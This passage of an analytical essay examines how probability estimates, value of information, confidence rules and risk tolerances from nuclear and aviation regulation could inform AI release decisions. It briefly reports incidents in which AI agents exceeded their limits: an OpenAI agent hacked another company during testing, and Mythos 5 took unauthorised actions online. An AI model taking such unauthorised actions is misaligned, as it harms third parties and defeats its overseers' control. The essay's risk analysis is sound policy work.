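If all four are true, the conclusion follows. But each can fail, as the choice of unit shows. Suppose two simultaneous attacks do four times the damage of one, because they overwhelm the emergency services. A 50% chance of two attacks and a 50% chance of none averages one attack, but the average damage is twice that of a single certain attack. The sceptic can fix this by averaging damage instead of attacks, but that requires knowing the probabilities of no attacks and of two, which the sceptic wanted to leave out.

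### A best estimate is not an average

In the attack-attempts example, the best estimate of 0.1 successful attacks a year would be within a tolerance of 0.3, but the average of 0.43 would exceed it.

The average is also hard to estimate without studying the extremes. In that example, more than half of the average comes from the 5% of possibilities in which the rate is above 1.7 a year, so an analyst who considers only the plausible middle of the range will miss most of what determines it. Decision-makers therefore need a distribution, even though the sceptic is right about how to use it.

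The Institute of Medicine warns that decision-makers who don't understand the uncertainty may rely on central estimates and ignore unlikely but extreme results, or may be too cautious and act on very conservative assumptions. Verbal ratings such as "low" can lead them to overlook extreme results, while worst-case bounds can lead to too much caution.

### What waiting and testing are worth

The premise that nobody can learn more before choosing is often false for AI developers, who can delay a release and run more tests. The value of information is the amount by which learning something improves the expected result of a decision. In the release example, a developer with perfect information would release the model when the loss is 0.2 and hold it back when the loss is 5:

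0.9 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

Releasing now is worth 0.32, so the information is worth 0.40, more than the release itself. For the model with a certain loss of 0.68, information is worth nothing because the loss is already known. Although the two models have the same average loss, a developer should test only the one whose loss is uncertain.

Real tests make mistakes, so the table includes a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

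| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.32 |
| Run the imperfect test, and release if there is no alarm | 0.57 |
| Release only if perfect information shows a small loss | 0.72 |
| Release now, and withdraw a dangerous model after a fifth of its benefit and harm | 0.64 |

The imperfect test is worth about 0.25, so the developer should run it if the burden of testing and delay is smaller than that. Information is worth less when a release is reversible. In the last row, where the developer can withdraw the model early, even perfect information beforehand adds only 0.08. The Institute of Medicine likewise says that a regulatory decision nobody revisits is riskier than one officials reassess often.

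This helps explain why OpenAI put so much effort into testing the open-weight gpt-oss before release. Withdrawing a model also works only if the developer notices the harm in time. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its biological classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations, so the final row may be too optimistic even for a model that a company hosts itself.

### Rules that require confidence

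Some decision-makers use rules other than minimising expected loss. For example, a regulator may require a developer to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below a limit. If the limit is one successful attack a year, the attack-attempts example fails because it has a 9% chance of exceeding that rate, even though its average is only 0.43. If research left the average unchanged but narrowed the 90% range from a factor of 17 on either side of the median to a factor of less than 3, the same threat would pass. Under such a rule, a developer can fail because its estimate is too uncertain, so it has a reason to reduce that uncertainty.

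A confidence rule doesn't limit how bad the unlikely outcomes can be, which is a serious weakness when the concern is catastrophe. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model will lead to 100 successful attacks a year and a 96% chance that it will lead to none. The model would pass a rule that requires 96% confidence that the rate is below one attack a year, even though the average is four. A regulator that uses a confidence rule for rare disasters should also limit the average.

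### Tolerances in nuclear power and aviation

Both kinds of rule need a stated risk tolerance. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two such tolerances for nuclear reactors. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had a roughly 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first tolerance allows reactor accidents to add about 5 in 10 million to that yearly risk.

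Calculating deaths means tracing an accident's effects from the reactor to the people it harms, so for everyday use the commission's staff adopted a simpler benchmark that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The commission also decided to compare average estimates with its goals for deaths, as the sceptic would recommend. But it wanted analysts to account for the uncertainties too, so that it could judge how much to trust the results.

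Aviation regulators worked backwards from the accident record. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly 10% of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

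The figure of 100 was only a rough assumption, but it turned a tolerance for the whole aircraft into a target for the engineers who design each part. European rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

The nuclear rule would be very strict if governments copied it for AI. GovAI put the existing probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or small group at 0.15% a year. The rule would let AI increase that risk by 0.1% of its current level, or 1.5 in a million a year. In GovAI's scenario of strong AI help, the probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, more than 5,000 times that limit. The rule would allow a much larger increase if the baseline included natural pandemics, so the choice of baseline could matter as much as the percentage.

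### Proposed limits for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose limits on risk itself. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think such limits are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

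A risk limit can also determine how effective the safeguards must be. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and a model without safeguards would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, the safeguards have to remove 99% of the risk. If the risk without safeguards could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the required reduction ranges from 90% to 99.9%, and the developer has to decide how much of that range to cover.

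Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come close to setting a risk tolerance but don't include a number. According to Mowshowitz, they call for no significant increase in the risk of catastrophic harm from any user or team of users, or from the theft of a model. A developer could estimate the increase carefully and still not know whether it was "significant".

The main argument for setting the risk tolerance first is that it determines whether a decision requires more than a range of estimates. Anthropic's range for novel weapons runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If the tolerance were 1 in 10 per decade, the whole range would be acceptable, and if it were 1 in 100,000, none of it would be. If it were 1 in 1,000, the decision would depend on how probability is spread within the range. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, organisations choose their criteria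 for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they identify or analyse any particular risk.

Risk estimates can be useful before anyone sets a limit on acceptable risk. In nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study came eleven years before the safety goals and was useful in the meantime. An AI developer can also use a probability distribution over harm to compare two safeguards without a limit, because the developer only has to know which one reduces harm more for the same cost. But without a limit, the developer cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It seems sensible to state a provisional limit now and revise it as the estimates improve.

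### Decisions that turned on uncertainty

AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an expert review, notes that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 and OpenAI's precautionary "High" classification were two such decisions. Neither company published a probability of harm, and it isn't clear that one would have changed either decision.

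The release example suggests why. Let p be the probability of the large loss. Suppose safeguards add a loss of 0.1, partly because they block some harmless requests, but reduce the large loss from 5 to 1.

value without safeguards = 1 − 0.2(1 − p) − 5p = 0.8 − 4.8p

value with safeguards = 0.9 − 0.2(1 − p) − p = 0.7 − 0.8p

Releasing with safeguards is the best of the three options, including not releasing at all, whenever p is between 2.5% and 87.5%. A developer can therefore choose this option knowing only that the danger is neither negligible nor nearly certain. Fuller estimates are more useful when safeguards are expensive or weak, or when the question is whether to stop.

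Safeguards can be expensive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the company's biological safeguards among measures that were very costly commercially. He says Anthropic adopted them because uplift trials had produced concerning results and because it had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse.

Anthropic's August 2026 document describes two further decisions. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, staff found that a faulty dataset was teaching it both to misbehave and to report its own misbehaviour. The model was then about twice as likely as Mythos Preview to continue a harmful answer that someone else had begun. Correcting the fault largely removed the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the faulty data, "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic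 also introduced Model 2 to its own staff in stages, starting where the company's controls were stronger. Mowshowitz approves of both decisions but thinks restarting should have been obvious.

Neither precaution seems to have depended on a probability of catastrophe. Staff had a specific doubt and a practical way to reduce the danger. Restarting training is also much easier before release than after, which made caution less burdensome.

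Some of the largest changes followed incidents rather than risk estimates. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, one of its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Such an incident provides information about risk, but it also causes harm, and a good estimate might have justified the same overhaul earlier.

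### A deadline that depends on a probability

A probability would likely matter most for Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz quotes the protections that Anthropic plans to complete by the time AI doubles the pace of progress. They include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work that AI searches for problems, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than outside bounty hunters do. He judges that Anthropic is not close to completing all of them.

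Anthropic said publicly in August that the doubling had not happened, so on a yes-or-no reading the protections were not yet due. But METR thinks it plausible that it had, and if the chance is anywhere near 40%, waiting for a clear answer is risky. Suppose that having incomplete protections after the threshold is five times as bad as rushing to complete them. Anthropic should then rush as soon as the chance of having crossed exceeds 20%. A probability near 40% would therefore justify finishing the work, even though a central estimate just below 2 or an answer of "not yet" would suggest waiting.

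### Whether moving from "very low" to "low" changed anything

Anthropic changed its misalignment rating in August and attributed the change to greater uncertainty, which makes it a useful test. The new rating does not appear to have altered any deployment. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the document mentions no such change, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff "heavily used" Model 2, the more capable of the two models at the centre of the assessment.

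Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, announces safeguard improvements made over the previous month, but presents them as a response to incidents during cybersecurity tests. In one, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. Anthropic blamed weak operational security, along with its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Incidents of this kind had also contributed to the higher rating. Anthropic would probably have made the same improvements if the rating had stayed at "very low".

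The April assessment of Mythos Preview was more closely tied to action. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its risk-reduction work to keep risks low, although it did not say by how much. Its policy has become less binding in another respect. In a list that Mowshowitz summarises, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of the policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the revision as necessary for flexibility.

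If developers take the same actions when a risk is rated "low" as when it is rated "very low", replacing those words with probability distributions will not change what they do. For better estimates to change decisions, developers would also have to say in advance what they would do at each level of risk.

Anthropic weighs expected costs and benefits in one broad decision, whether to keep developing frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concludes in its August document that the benefits outweigh the costs. The benefits it lists include delaying the wider release of Mythos Preview, supporting some safety laws and publishing information about risks. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the list but doubts that Anthropic can judge its own case objectively. If Anthropic gave even rough numbers, readers could calculate how large the risk would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

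### False precision, gaming and competition

One objection to fuller estimates is that they look more exact than the evidence allows. This does more harm when the estimates are near the point at which the decision would change. In the release example without safeguards, the developer should release the model if the chance of the large loss is below 1 in 6 (about 17%) and hold it back if the chance is above that. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10% would still make the same decision, but those who disagree about whether it is 10% or 30% would not. Publishing the range together with the 1 in 6 threshold would reveal this disagreement about what to do, which a single figure of 15% would conceal.

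The objection is more persuasive when experts cannot agree even roughly on how the harm would occur. The Institute of Medicine considers probabilities less useful under such "deep uncertainty". It suggests describing very different scenarios, including pessimistic ones, and looking for measures that work acceptably in all of them. Loss of control of AI is probably such a case. A developer might do better to show that its safeguards work in five different scenarios than to invent probabilities for them.

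Developers could also manipulate the numbers. A company that estimates a risk at 1 in 8,000, when its limit is 1 in 10,000, has a strong incentive to find more optimistic experts or define the harm more narrowly. But verbal estimates are easier to manipulate because nobody can tell exactly when their meaning has changed. If a numerical estimate moves from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 12,000 shortly before a release, outsiders can ask which input changed and why. Independent review makes that question harder to avoid. When Anthropic published its August document, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request such a review, according to Mowshowitz, though METR later reviewed parts of the document.

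Competition may influence decisions more than any risk estimate does. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei argues that Anthropic can do far more to raise safety standards across the industry if it is at the frontier. A company that believes this will be reluctant to stop, whatever its estimates. It may also expect that holding back would prevent little harm because a rival will soon release a similar model.

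The calculation should include that expectation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival would cause the same loss anyway, and that two releases do no more harm than one. Holding back then avoids only half of the expected loss, and the value of perfect information falls from 0.40 to 0.15. That value reaches zero only when the rival is at least 80% likely to cause the loss, so competition weakens the case for waiting and testing but does not necessarily remove it. A limit that applied to every developer would strengthen the case again, because a rival could not release the model that a more cautious company had held back.
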